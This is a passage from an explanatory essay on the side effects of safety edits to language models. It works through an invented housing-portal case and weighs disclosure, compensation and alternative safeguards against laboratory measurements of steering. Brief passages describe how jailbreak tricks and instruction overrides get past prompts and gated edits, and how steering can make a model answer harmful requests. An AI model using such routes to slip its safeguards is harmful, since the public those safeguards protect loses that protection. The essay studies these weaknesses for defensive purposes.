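| Date of review | Three months after release |
| Conditions for reversal | Replace the edit when a repaired version reads at least 94% of language A names and scores below 30% on hazard questions. If there is none by the review date, withdraw the edit from the councils' version |

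Comparing version 4.2 with version 4.1 would show the council what it had lost, but not whether the edit or something else in the update caused the loss. Comparing version 4.2 with and without the edit would show whether the edit was the cause. A developer that edits a finished model can always make this second comparison if it keeps a copy of the original.

The developer describes the method only in general terms because a precise recipe might help someone reverse the edit. The council needs to know what happened to the names, and knowing the exact layer wouldn't help it. Outsiders learn more from how strongly the edit affects the model than from the strength setting, which would mean nothing to them without the code. The developer also discloses in the entry that it tried two weaker settings, so a critic can ask whether one of them would have spared language A.

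The results need a little interpretation. For language B the drop amounts to two forms out of 200, which could be chance, but the 80 forms lost in language A could not. (How many forms a developer should test is a separate problem, as is showing that the model in service is the one the record describes.)

Unless the people who approved the release are named, nobody may be held responsible for accepting a known loss. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* mentions an earlier proposal to record "decision provenance", meaning where a decision came from. Here, two people would be on record as accepting a score of 56 percent for language A. They may have had good reasons, which others could judge using the target risk and hazard scores on the same page.

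### Would anyone read it?

Long disclosures often go unread. Chae and colleagues address this objection, citing a 2011 article by Ben-Shahar and Schneider on why mandatory disclosure fails. Labels and privacy notices often do little to inform people and can crowd out more useful information. Chae and colleagues reply that model cards are for technically capable organisations rather than ordinary consumers, and that developers should be selective about what they include.

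The reply works better for a software company than for a town council, which may have nobody able to interpret a benchmark. It doesn't work at all for applicants, who need a sentence or two in plain language, such as "This version often misreads surnames from language A." Reuel and colleagues included such a summary view in their database after interviewing 12 evaluators, engineers and policy specialists. Technical readers get a list of missing settings, while readers of the summary learn that nobody documented how the testers prompted the model. The interviewees generally liked the cards, although that's weaker evidence than a test of whether readers make better decisions.

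The developer can also help by sending the record to the people who need it instead of waiting for them to look. Mamirov and colleagues recommend publishing documentation that software can read. The portal could then compare the languages on its forms with those in the record and warn the council before installing the update. Most applicants would never see the record, but they'd benefit if one council officer or housing adviser did.

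A harder objection is that a list of tested groups can make the untested ones less visible. A reader who sees 63 languages may assume that all the important ones are there. The field for untested groups helps only if the developer checks its tests against a reference list and names what is missing, since an entry like "other languages" would be useless. The draft uses the languages that councils report among their applicants, and a developer that advertises support for 119 languages could reasonably list which of them it hadn't tested.

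Even a complete list of languages would miss some combinations of language and other traits. Mitchell and colleagues recall a 1976 lawsuit in which Emma DeGraffenreid accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges rejected the claim because the company hired both women and Black people, overlooking that the women it hired were white and the Black people it hired were men. Similarly, a model might handle most names from language A and most double surnames, but fail on double surnames from language A.

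Small groups also raise a privacy problem. Fairness Cards allow developers to leave out very small groups when the test uses private records, which could exclude the people at issue here. Testing with invented names on invented forms avoids this, much as the template sentences did for the toxicity classifier, but someone who knows the language has to check that the names are realistic.

Publishing the list could also change which groups lose out. A developer that knows which names it must report on can protect them when it designs the edit. Samanta and colleagues showed that shielding one feature can stretch other activations, so the damage might move to a group that isn't on the list. To guard against this, a council or a language association could keep its own set of names secret from the developer and test each new version with them.

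## The view that developers should compensate or restore those who lose

Once the developer publishes an edit record, the council knows that version 4.2 misreads many names from language A, but the applicants who lost their places in the queue are no better off until somebody acts on it. On the third view, the developer must restore the service or pay the people who lost it, even if making the edit was right.

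The view draws on *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), in which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum treated people as accountable when they step forward to answer for harm they caused through their own fault. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, applies this idea to machine learning. It adds the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition, in which an actor must explain itself to a forum that can question, judge and perhaps punish it. In the portal case, the actor is the developer, and the forum would include the applicants, the councils and anyone who represents them, such as a housing charity. Publishing a record gives the forum an explanation but no power to act on it.

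Accountability also differs from liability. According to Cooper and colleagues, accountable parties answer for a harm and liable parties compensate the victims. A developer could do either without the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* quotes Nissenbaum, who wanted answers even for "individual losses of time, convenience, and contentment". Losing a place in a housing queue is at least as serious as these losses.

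### Four barriers in the portal case

Nissenbaum described four barriers that let people avoid answering for harm done through computers, and all four would come up in the portal case.

When many people work on a system, it's hard to tell who caused a failure. Nissenbaum called this the problem of many hands. One team at the developer chose the edit, another tested it, and a manager approved the release. The council supplied the records that the portal matches names against. Machine learning involves even more people, because companies build specialized products on general models that somebody else trained. Still, Cooper and colleagues regard tracing the harm as a solvable technical problem. An edit to a finished model should be one of the easier cases, since the developer can run the same forms with and without it.

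When many parties contribute to a harm, it can also be hard to tell who deserves an answer. Of the 100 applicants from the minority-language group at each council, 40 lost their places and the other 60 only faced a higher risk of losing them. The developer plausibly owes all 100 an explanation and a repair, but it owes compensation only to the 40.

"Bugs" are the second barrier, because developers can present errors as inevitable. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin-cancer detector that is 94 percent accurate. As long as no more than 6 percent of its answers are wrong, its makers can dismiss each wrong answer as expected. The portal's developer could say the same about a 0.4-point fall in overall accuracy. But the excuse is weaker for errors caused by an edit than for ordinary errors, because the model read these names correctly the week before.

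A council officer who tells an applicant that "the system rejected the form" is blaming the computer, which Nissenbaum compared to blaming the bullet in a shooting. If a jury likewise assigned 40 percent of the fault to the model, which owns nothing, an applicant who lost $500 would recover only $300 unless a company had to cover the model's share. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) uses mock jurors to study how people reassign such fault.

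The last barrier is ownership without liability, in which software companies claim ownership of their products but use their terms of service to disclaim responsibility for defects. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a contract can settle how the provider and the deployer share a loss but does nothing for the person harmed. The council might get a refund while the applicant, who has no contract with the developer, gets nothing.

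Cooper and colleagues suggest strict liability where such barriers make blame hard to establish. Victims then receive compensation without having to show fault, and whoever was best placed to prevent the harm pays. This suits safety edits because applicants can lose something even when the developer had good reasons for the edit and tested it carefully.

### Who can avoid the loss most cheaply

The idea of charging the party best placed to prevent a harm comes from the economic analysis of law. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) argues that when nobody is sure whether an activity is worth the harm it does, the law should put the cost of the harm on the party best able to weigh the activity's benefits against that harm. For accidents and pollution, this suggests charging the party that can avoid the harm most cheaply.

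An article in Lawfare, a US publication on law and security, applies this to AI and concludes that the developer is generally that party, because it controls training, design and safeguards and can spread the cost through its prices. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) proposes looking at who has information such as test results, who can alter the design, and who has the resources to prevent or remedy harm. A developer that has just edited its own model fits all three criteria well.

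The portal case is a little less clear. Suppose testing names would cost the developer $50,000 and repairing the edit another $450,000. A clerk can check a form for $2.50, and an applicant who calls to make sure the form went through spends $10 worth of time. As before, each of 500 councils receives 10,000 forms a year, 100 of them from the affected group. These figures are all invented.

| Precaution | Cost if everyone knows which names fail | Cost if nobody knows yet |
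|---|---|---|
| Developer repairs the edit | $450,000, once | $500,000, once, including the test |
| Councils check forms by hand | $125,000 a year | $12.5 million a year |
| Applicants call to check | $500,000 a year | $50 million a year |

The failures cost $10 million a year. Until someone finds out which names fail, checking by hand costs more than it saves, and only the developer can avoid the loss at a reasonable cost. Once the developer has published the problem, the councils can avoid the loss most cheaply for the first 3.6 years, which may well be longer than the version stays in service.

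But if the model's other customers, such as banks, clinics and employers, had to spend another $500,000 a year on similar checks, the repair would pay for itself in under nine months. *Principles for product liability with application to AI* makes the general point that one design change can spare every user from having to take constant care.

When nobody can tell who the cheapest avoider is, Calabresi and Melamed would put the loss on the party that can most easily get the right party to act. Here that is the developer, which already has a contract with each council and could pay for the checks. The 50,000 applicants could hardly organise to pay for a repair. A developer that has to bear the loss will buy whichever precaution costs least, so it should be liable even when a clerk could prevent the loss more cheaply.

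The councils still need a reason to be careful. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warns that when several parties can each reduce a harm, any party that bears none of the cost will do too little to prevent it. The developer could, for example, reimburse councils for the hand checks, and a council that ignored a clear warning could pay for the failures that followed.

The exact split may matter less than it seems. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market with one AI provider and several competing firms that use its model. When a regulator moves part of an existing liability from the firms to the provider, safety spending and profits stay the same, because the provider recovers its share through higher fees. Councils don't compete for customers as these firms do, but a developer could pass the cost on to them too. If the result carries over, whether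 anyone has to pay the applicants should matter more to them than which organisation pays first.

### Payment without a veto

Calabresi and Melamed also distinguish two ways of protecting something a person is entitled to. Under a property rule, anyone who wants it must buy it at a price the holder accepts. Under a liability rule, they may take it without the holder's consent but must pay a price set by a court or another public body.

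One of their examples shows why consent can be impractical. A town wants to turn 1,000 plots of land into a park. The owners value their plots at $8,000 each, or $8 million, and 100,000 townspeople would pay $100 each, or $10 million. Everyone could gain from the sale, but it may fall through if enough owners hold out for a share of the extra $2 million, a problem that compulsory purchase solves.

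The safety edit resembles the park because a single refusal could block it. If a property rule gave every applicant a right to the old service, the developer would need 50,000 agreements before adding a safeguard that protects the whole country. A liability rule allows the edit but requires somebody to pay for the losses it causes, which the safety-first calculation did not.

A well-known weakness of compulsory purchase is that the official price may be too low for someone attached to the land. Similarly, some applicants lose far more than the assumed $500 and would rather have their place in the queue back than the money.

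### Compensation for vaccine injuries

Vaccines protect almost everyone who takes them and injure a very small number. The United States has a no-fault scheme for the injured, which Congress created in 1986. *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026), a brief from the health policy organisation KFF, explains that Congress acted after lawsuits had driven some manufacturers out of the market and the rest had raised their prices.

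A tax on vaccines pays for the scheme. *About the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program*, published by HRSA, the agency that runs it, gives the rate as $0.75 per dose for each disease prevented, so the tax on a dose of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine is $2.25. The fund held $4.66 billion in September 2025.

An injured person files a petition with the US Court of Federal Claims. Health department staff review the medical evidence, and one of eight special masters, who act much like judges, decides the case. The petitioner doesn't have to prove negligence. A table lists recognised injuries for each vaccine and how soon the first symptom must appear. If the injury fits the table, the court usually presumes the vaccine caused it. Otherwise the petitioner has to prove the cause with medical records or expert opinion.

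The scheme usually pays the petitioner's lawyer even if the claim fails. Awards can cover medical expenses, lost wages and up to $250,000 for pain and suffering, according to slides from HRSA (2025).

By the end of the 2025 fiscal year, the scheme had decided 25,026 petitions and found 48 percent of them eligible for compensation. It had made 12,409 payments totaling $4.89 billion, averaging about $394,000. A separate US scheme for products used in health emergencies has no injury table for COVID-19 vaccines, holds no hearings and sets a higher standard of proof. By March 2026 it had decided 6,827 claims about those vaccines and found 95 eligible. These claims may have been weaker, but the contrast suggests that a fund is of little use to people who can't meet its standard of proof.

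Some of this would carry over to the portal, where the edit record could serve as the injury table. If the record lists names from language A as a known failure of version 4.2, those running the scheme could presume that the edit caused any misreading of such a name while that version was in service. A levy of $2 on each of the 5 million forms would cover the $10 million of losses.

A hearing makes sense for a claim worth hundreds of thousands of dollars, but it would cost more than a $500 claim is worth. Most applicants wouldn't file a claim anyway, because they don't know why the portal rejected them.

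Payment would therefore have to be automatic. Each council could run its stored forms through the model with and without the edit, and pay any applicant whose name only the unedited version reads correctly. Engineers call each such case a negative flip. This works only if the council keeps the forms and the developer keeps the unedited version.

Without that comparison, cause is harder to prove than for many vaccine injuries. Nothing about a misread surname shows whether the edit or some other change in the update caused it. There is also no time for evidence to build up. US officials proposed adding shoulder injuries to the vaccine injury table in 2015 and added them in 2017. A developer might replace its model several times in two years.

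*Acting with AI* (2026), a paper on liability for AI agents, argues that strict liability serves victims better when evidence is truly unavailable. It also argues that missing evidence isn't neutral if the developer or deployer controlled the logs. By the same reasoning, a developer who deleted the unedited version of the model shouldn't benefit from the resulting doubt.

The vaccine tax is also a poor template for encouraging care, because its amount depends on how many diseases a dose prevents, not on how many people the vaccine injures. That may be tolerable for vaccines, which regulators must approve first. A flat levy on AI models would compensate applicants but give developers no reason to test their edits.

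### Remedies other than money

A developer could also restore some of what people lost. The remedies below adapt ordinary software practice to the portal. Nobody appears to have worked them out specifically for safety edits.

| Remedy | In the portal case | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback for affected users | The councils return to version 4.1 for everything | The weapons knowledge comes back too |
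| Access to the earlier version for one task | Version 4.1 reads the names and 4.2 does the rest | The developer has to run and secure two versions |
| Repair deadline | The developer fixes the edit by a set date or withdraws it from the portal | A good repair may not exist |
| Service credits | The councils pay less until the repair | The applicants get nothing unless the councils pass it on |
| Test data made with the language community | The developer pays speakers of language A to write and check realistic names | It comes too late for people who have already lost out |

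Using the earlier version only for names looks the most promising. If the portal sends it only application forms and accepts only a name back, it would be very hard for anyone to extract weapons knowledge that way. A developer who used steering could switch the steering off for that one task.

Only the council can put applicants back in the queue, by finding the rejected forms and restoring their original dates. The developer can pay for this work, which would probably be worth more to most applicants than any credit or discount.

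### Would liability discourage safety work?

A developer who has to pay for side effects might make fewer safety edits. In the invented example, the developer would owe $10 million in compensation while nearly all of the $25 million benefit goes to the public, so a company that considered only its own finances would not make the edit.

The deterrent is smaller than $10 million, because the developer can avoid most of that cost. Testing and repairing the edit costs $500,000, and paying the councils for hand checks costs less than that in the first year. The objection is much stronger for losses that no reasonable test would have found, because the developer can't avoid those.

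Tsoy's model supports the distinction. It divides the firms' costs into a part that remains however much anyone spends on safety, a, and a part that safety spending can reduce, b. Making the provider liable for new losses adds aₚ to the first part and bₚ to the second. If w is the cost of running the model, the incentive to spend on safety depends on

(1 − a − aₚ − w) × (b + bₚ)

Here 1 is the highest price any customer would pay. Suppose a is 0.2, b is 0.02 and w is 0.1. Without the new liability, the product is 0.014. If the liability adds 0.01 to both a and b, the product rises to 0.0207 and safety spending goes up. If it adds 0.1 to a, the unavoidable part, and only 0.002 to b, the product falls to 0.0132 and safety spending goes down, because the liability has reduced the profits that made the spending worthwhile.

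The framework fits this case imperfectly because it covers accidents such as toxic output or bad advice and assumes that safety work never makes a model less useful. At the portal, the safety edit makes the model less useful for some users.

Liability for side effects might also correct an existing bias in developers' incentives. The legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan, who gives a qualified defence of negligence law for AI models, describes tort law as society's most general legal means of governing serious risks of physical injury. If developers expect lawsuits over disasters but not over misread names, they have a reason to edit heavily and ignore the side effects.

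One way to meet the objection is a safe harbour, which limits the liability of anyone who takes specified precautions. *Tort Liability for Software Developers* (2009) quotes a US government review of cybersecurity that suggested "reduced liability in exchange for improved security". The review was about security in general, but the idea applies easily to safety edits. A developer who tested the languages its customers use, published the losses and met the repair deadline would have to restore the service but wouldn't owe damages.

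That leaves the applicants who lost out before the repair with nothing, unless a shared fund pays them. Because the whole public benefits from the safeguard, there is a fair case for financing part of the fund through general taxation. The rest could come from a levy on developers that rises when they miss repair deadlines, which would avoid the main weakness of the vaccine tax.

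## The view that internals should not be edited when another safeguard would do

If the developer had blocked requests for weapons knowledge before they reached the model, instead of editing its internals, the portal would have kept reading names from language A, and nobody would owe the applicants anything. On this view, a developer should edit a model's internals only after finding that no gentler safeguard gives enough protection.

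Supporters of this view argue that internal edits are blunt, since developers can't reliably predict which other features an edit will disturb. If a simpler method protects the public equally well, users lose service with no gain in safety. A developer who picks the edit anyway has chosen to impose that loss and can't defend it as necessary for safety.

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) come closest to this position in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Actionable Interpretability*. They ask researchers who work on model internals to show that their methods beat prompting or finetuning, and that an intervention leaves the model's other abilities intact. But they count targeted edits among the most promising uses of interpretability, because retraining a flawed model is expensive and can also have unexpected effects.

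### Steering compared with plain instructions

The argument depends on whether simpler methods work as well. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AxBench* on 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. They tried to make two of Google's open models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, work each concept into answers to unrelated requests. For prompting, they put an instruction about the concept, written by another language model, before the request. For most of the steering methods, they derived a direction for each concept from 144 example texts and added it to the activations at one layer.

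A language model then judged each answer, giving 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, for relevance to the request and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, but a single rating of zero makes the whole score zero. A model that praises the bridge but ignores the question therefore scores zero. To test steering fairly, Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each concept and chose the best on a separate set of requests.

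Prompting had the highest average score, at 0.894. The best finetuning method scored 0.741 and the best steering method scored 0.543. The standard method of subtracting one average activation from another scored 0.239. Directions from sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that split activations into many candidate features, scored 0.165.

Finetuning changes the weights or activations, so it can have the same kinds of side effects as other internal edits. Only the prompting result supports leaving the internals alone.

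A second experiment in *AxBench* may support the view more strongly. Wu and colleagues used the same directions to detect whether a text contained a concept, without changing the model. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the difference of averages scored 0.942, and asking a language model scored 0.929. A developer could therefore use the internal signal to detect a dangerous request and refuse it, instead of editing the model.

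The ranking's relevance to safety is less clear, because getting a model to mention a bridge is a different task from keeping weapons knowledge away from a determined attacker. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) also points out that AxBench checks for unintended effects only through fluency and instruction following. A model could score perfectly on both and still misread every surname from language A.

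### Later methods narrowed the gap

Steering scored poorly partly because of how the researchers chose the directions. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found that many autoencoder features detect a pattern in the input but have little influence on the output. Selecting features by their influence on the output raised the score considerably, although their run without this selection also beat the original result. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, selected features using labelled forum posts and came close to one of the finetuning methods, but not to prompting. They still regard steering with such features as controlled damage to the model, and therefore as less useful in production.

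Training the vector helped more. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) trains it on pairs of answers with and without the concept. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, apply a trained vector to only a few tokens of the prompt. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, noticed that an instruction changes the activations strongly at some tokens and barely at others, whereas ordinary steering applies the same strength at every token. They trained their edits to imitate the instruction's uneven effect.

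The scores below are for the same set of 500 concepts on Gemma-2-9B.

| Method | Tested by | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Wu and colleagues | 1.075 |
| Difference of averages | Wu and colleagues | 0.322 |
| Autoencoder features, original selection | Wu and colleagues | 0.191 |
| Autoencoder features selected by influence on output | Arad and colleagues | 0.546 |
| Vector trained on pairs of answers | *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* | 0.892 |
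| Trained vector on a few prompt tokens | Bao and colleagues | 0.905 |
| Trained imitation of prompting, in all layers | Heyman and Vandeputte | 1.120 |

Heyman and Vandeputte's method also beat prompting on the smaller Gemma model, though the answers became noticeably less relevant. But in October, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) reported in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* that prompting still outscored their own steering method on AxBench, by 0.97 to 0.78 on Llama-3.1-8B. Their method did better on tests of truthfulness, personality and emotion. On Gemma-2-9B, an instruction lowered the truthfulness score from 79.5 to 71.9, while steering raised it to 92.2.

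The claim that simple methods work as well as editing a model's internals was stronger in early 2025 than it is now. Whether they do depends on the model and the task, so a developer can't settle the question by citing a benchmark and has to run the comparison.

Prompting is also weak against users who try to override it, which is when a safeguard matters most. When Bao and colleagues added to users' requests a demand to leave the concept out, prompting held up worst of the methods they tested. Someone trying to extract weapons knowledge would make this kind of demand.

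### Who pays for each safeguard

Every alternative has a cost of its own, and the costs fall on different people.

| Safeguard | Who carries the cost | What they lose |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers that check requests and answers | People whose legitimate work resembles the danger, such as toxicologists and security testers | Answers, through false refusals |
| Removing hazardous texts before training | Everyone who needs the subject | Knowledge the model never acquires |
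| Verified access for professionals | Professionals, especially those with no employer to vouch for them | Time spent on paperwork, or access altogether |
| Instructions in the prompt | The public | Some protection, when an attacker overrides the instructions |
| Edit to the internals | Anyone who relies on a feature that overlaps with the target | Correct answers, often without knowing it |

A classifier may cause more failures than an edit. Suppose it wrongly blocks 1 percent of the 5 million housing forms that the councils process each year. That would be 50,000 forms, compared with 20,000 failures from the edit. The real rate should be far lower, since a housing form looks nothing like a request for a weapon. But blocked forms are easy to notice, and clerks could handle all 50,000 for $125,000, at $2.50 each. The edit's failures cost $10 million because nobody knows which forms to check.

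That advantage disappears if the council's software treats a blocked form as a rejected one. A classifier can also treat people differently because of their names, much as ChatGPT once cut off answers containing certain personal names.

Verified access works best alongside a classifier, because it helps the people the classifier refuses most often. It would do little for the applicants, who can't prove a professional need to have their names read correctly. Removing training data spreads the loss more evenly, but it comes too late for a model already in service.

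The view is weakest for open-weight models. Anyone who runs their own copy can delete the instructions and switch off the classifier, so the developer has to either remove training data or edit the weights. Once the model is trained, the developer can only edit the weights or keep them private.

### Edits that act only when needed

Researchers who work on edits can reply that only some methods are blunt. A gate, for instance, can restrict an edit to risky requests. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* describes one such method, GUARD-IT.

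To prepare it, the developer sorts the texts that the model should forget into clusters by topic. A small separate language model does this by turning each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding. For each cluster, the developer stores the centre of the embeddings and the main model's average activation. When a request arrives:

1. The small model computes the embedding of the request.
2. The gate calculates the cosine between that embedding and the centre of each cluster.
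3. If every cosine is below 0.55, the main model answers without any edit.
4. Otherwise, the method averages the stored activations of the matching clusters and removes the part they share with text the model should keep.
5. It subtracts a fraction of the resulting direction from the activations at one early layer, then stretches or shrinks them back to their original length.

In two dimensions, subtracting (1, 0) from an activation of (3, 4) gives (2, 4), and restoring the original length of 5 gives about (2.24, 4.47). The activation's direction has changed but its length has not, which disturbs the later layers less than if the length had changed too.

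In the main test, the researchers tried to make Llama models forget facts about invented authors. On the 1-billion-parameter model, the gate fired on 86 percent of the questions it was meant to catch and 1 percent of unrelated ones. When the researchers wrapped the questions in common tricks for getting round safeguards, the share caught fell from 86 to 74 percent. The model's score for general usefulness stayed at 0.60, but fell to zero when they removed the gate and the clusters and steered every request.

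If the gate fired on 1 percent of the 50,000 forms the portal receives from the affected group, and the edit still spoiled 40 percent of those, 200 applicants a year would lose out instead of 20,000.

A critic can answer that the gate is itself a classifier, so the developer could refuse the requests it catches instead of editing the model. The paper tests a similar approach, in which the gate adds an instruction to refuse. The instruction did much worse than the edit, scoring 0.13 for forgetting against 0.68, and the answers still closely resembled the facts the model was supposed to forget. But a developer could have the gate return a fixed refusal without running the model. The paper also cites a 2024 study by Thaker and colleagues, in which prompts and output filters matched finetuning at keeping unwanted knowledge out of the answers.

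A refusal is also visible to the user, whereas GUARD-IT often produces fluent but false answers. When one edited model was asked about an author whose father was a florist and whose mother was a game developer, its answer made the mother the florist and the father a chef. A false answer may be acceptable when the gate has caught an attacker, but it's a bad way to treat someone whose harmless question set off the gate.

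The results also do not show how the gate behaves outside English. The paper's three benchmarks and the small model that computes the embeddings are all English. A gate based on matching words worked equally well in these tests, which suggests that the task required little more than spotting the topic's vocabulary. A dangerous request in another language might share almost none of that vocabulary and pass through the gate. Minority-language names might also trigger the gate more often than the 1 percent measured on English questions. According to *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, the benchmark CLaS-Bench covers steering in 32 languages, so testing a gate across languages is at least feasible.

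### Edits designed to spare other abilities

Other methods try to make the edit itself more precise. Bao and colleagues, for example, apply a steering vector to just four tokens of the prompt. On school-level arithmetic problems, Gemma-2-9B scored 93.0 percent without steering, 66.8 percent with this vector, and 4.2 percent with a similar vector applied to every token. The narrower edit did much less damage, but an instruction in the prompt lowered the score only to 88.6 percent.

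Xenos and colleagues studied how to estimate the direction, using training sets in which about 90 percent of the examples came from one irrelevant topic. The ordinary method produced a direction that pointed largely towards that topic, with a cosine of 0.85, and its steering score fell by 46 percent. Their method compares the target concept with several others and discards whatever varies among all of them. It cut the cosine to 0.07 and the drop in steering score to 12 percent.

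If a developer's examples of weapons text came mostly from reports on one war, names could end up in the direction in the same way. The method might fix this, but presumably only if the comparison texts contain the same names.

A developer can also steer a model during training. Chen and colleagues steered a model toward an unwanted trait, such as flattery, while training it on texts likely to teach it that trait. Because the steering already supplies the trait, training builds less of it into the weights, and the developer removes the steering afterwards. This preserved general knowledge better than steering the finished model. However, it makes side effects harder to trace, because the developer has no unsteered version for comparison unless it trains a second model.

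### Recording the comparison

Under this view, developers should test the alternatives before they choose an edit, and keep the results. They could add the comparison to the edit record as an extra page. All the results below are invented.

| Safeguard | Dangerous requests that still get a useful answer | Language A names read correctly | Other costs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 96% | None |
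| Instruction in the prompt | 40% | 95% | Slightly longer processing |
| Classifier with fixed refusals | 8% | 96% | Refuses 4% of toxicologists' legitimate questions |
| Gated edit | 10% | 95% | False answers when the gate fires by mistake |
| Unlearning | 5% | 56% | None |

With these results, unlearning stops three more dangerous requests in every hundred than the classifier does, but it lowers performance in language A by 40 percentage points. The developer might still choose unlearning, for example because it plans to publish the weights, but it would have to put that reason in writing. A developer that runs the model on its own servers would struggle to explain why the classifier wasn't enough.

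The developer should also test combining an edit with another safeguard. When Heyman and Vandeputte added steering to an instruction in the prompt, Gemma-2-9B followed formatting instructions 93.1 percent of the time, up from 85.7 percent with the prompt alone. A classifier combined with a much weaker edit might protect better than either alone and leave most of the names unaffected.

A developer could also bias the comparison, perhaps unintentionally, by tuning its favourite safeguard and neglecting the rest. The score for autoencoder features on AxBench nearly tripled after researchers who believed in the method applied it more carefully. The record should therefore show how much effort went into each alternative, and outsiders should be able to propose better versions of those the developer rejected.

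## How far do the effects of an edit spread beyond its target?

The four views rest partly on different guesses about how much an edit changes besides its target. If it changes little else, the safety-first view is easy to defend, and a short list of tests will catch most of the losses. If it changes dozens of other behaviours, nobody can write a complete list of tests, compensation costs more, and a developer has a better reason to try a classifier first.

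No developer appears to have published a measurement of how far an edit's effects spread in a live product. Researchers have made many such measurements in the laboratory, mostly by steering small open models and then testing behaviours they hadn't meant to change.

### Feature steering in Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes an early experiment on a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers chose 29 features that seemed related to social bias or political ideology, out of millions they had found with a sparse autoencoder, and added each one to the model's activations at strengths from −20 to 20. At each strength, they tested the model on two knowledge exams, MMLU and the medical PubMedQA. They also tested it on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions covering nine kinds of social bias, and on some questions about abortion and immigration.

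Accuracy on the exams held up between about −5 and 5 and fell steeply outside that range. To the researchers' surprise, the range was the same for all 29 features. Soo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions*, found a similar pattern in Gemma-2-2B with four steering methods. Scores stayed close to normal up to a strength of about 50 on their own scale, then collapsed between 50 and 150. (They used only five questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, so a single question was worth a third of a point.)

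Anthropic found side effects from edits well within the range that a developer might consider harmless. Turning a feature for awareness of gender bias up from −5 to 5 raised the gender bias score by 10 percent and the age bias score by 13 percent, although the feature has no obvious connection with age. A feature for anti-abortion views raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 percentage points, while the feature for immigration itself raised it by only 3.9, the reverse of what one would expect from their labels.

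Some side effects were beneficial. Strengthening a feature for considering multiple perspectives reduced all nine kinds of bias measured, without lowering accuracy on the BBQ benchmark.

These figures measure the change from one end of the steering range to the other, but a developer who starts from the unedited model, at 0, would cover only half of that range. Anthropic also sampled only ten answers per question, which made the results noisy. In a small trial, instructions in the prompt had side effects comparable to those of steering, which weakens the argument that developers should use prompts because edits affect more than their target.

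### How many other behaviours change

Ong and colleagues made the broadest count of these side effects. They steered three open models towards or away from about 50 behaviours, one at a time, and had another model score the answers from 1 to 4 on 67 behaviours. Between 33 and 50 percent of the pairs of steered and scored behaviours they tested showed a real effect. On average, steering one behaviour changed 22 to 33 others.

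Most of these effects were small. The median was 0.20 to 0.25 of a point across the whole range of usable strengths, compared with 0.007 for steering in a random direction. The largest tenth exceeded 0.76 of a point on the two bigger models.

The effects were also less varied than you might expect from the count, because a single pattern accounted for about 64 percent of the variation. In that pattern, the steered model became either wordier, with more explanation and initiative, or terser. Most people would find this a minor annoyance, but it could break a housing portal whose software accepts only a name.

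How far the effects spread depended on which behaviour was steered. In the smallest model, steering the model's initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering its detection of harmful intent changed 9. This is mildly encouraging for safety edits, but the evidence comes from one direction in one model.

Two behaviours often didn't affect each other in the same way. Steering that model to be more thorough made it admit uncertainty more often, but steering it to admit uncertainty made it less thorough. In 18 to 26 percent of the pairs in which each behaviour affected the other, the two effects had opposite signs like this. A developer therefore can't infer the effect of editing one behaviour from a test of editing the other.

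*Does Steering Break Your Model?* compares how far effects spread under 23 methods, using two Gemma 2 models and 15 measures. Stronger steering generally did more damage. No steering method put more of the target concept into the answers than a well-written prompt without also causing more side effects overall. This includes Heyman and Vandeputte's method, which had beaten prompting on AxBench. On the larger model, it raised the concept score by 1.30 points out of 2, with an average loss of 0.12 across eleven side-effect measures, each rescaled to a common range.

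The average weights every measure equally, and some steering methods did better than prompting on particular abilities, so a developer who cares mainly about one task could reasonably rank the methods differently. Weak steering sometimes improved scores unrelated to the target. These gains disappeared or turned into losses when the researchers reversed the steering direction, so they probably came from real links between concepts and not from a general benefit of small disturbances.

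### When one safety behaviour moves another

*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) focused on behaviours that matter for safety. It applied five steering methods to Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B and tested the results on 17 datasets. Some runs made the models more willing to answer harmful requests, the opposite of a safety edit. The others were meant to reduce social bias or hallucination (false or unsupported statements), as a developer might.

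They summarised the side effects in one number, which they call entanglement:

entanglement = √(average of (score after − score before)²)

Entanglement is the square root of the average squared change in score across every dataset outside the area the steering targets. Squaring stops gains and losses from cancelling out. If one of four tests rises by 20 points, one falls by 20 and two don't change, the average change is zero but the entanglement is √(800/4), or about 14.

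Steering barely affected reasoning, where entanglement stayed below 2 percent whatever the target. It most affected social behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring a brand, and moral and political judgements. Entanglement in these areas exceeded 10 percent on Llama and reached about 5 percent on the other two models. Across all runs, the largest fall in any social behaviour was 76 percent.

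The direction of a change was hard to predict. Steering against hallucination moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. In one setting it also made Llama more openly biased and more willing to answer harmful requests, so a developer trying to make Llama more truthful could have released a less safe model.

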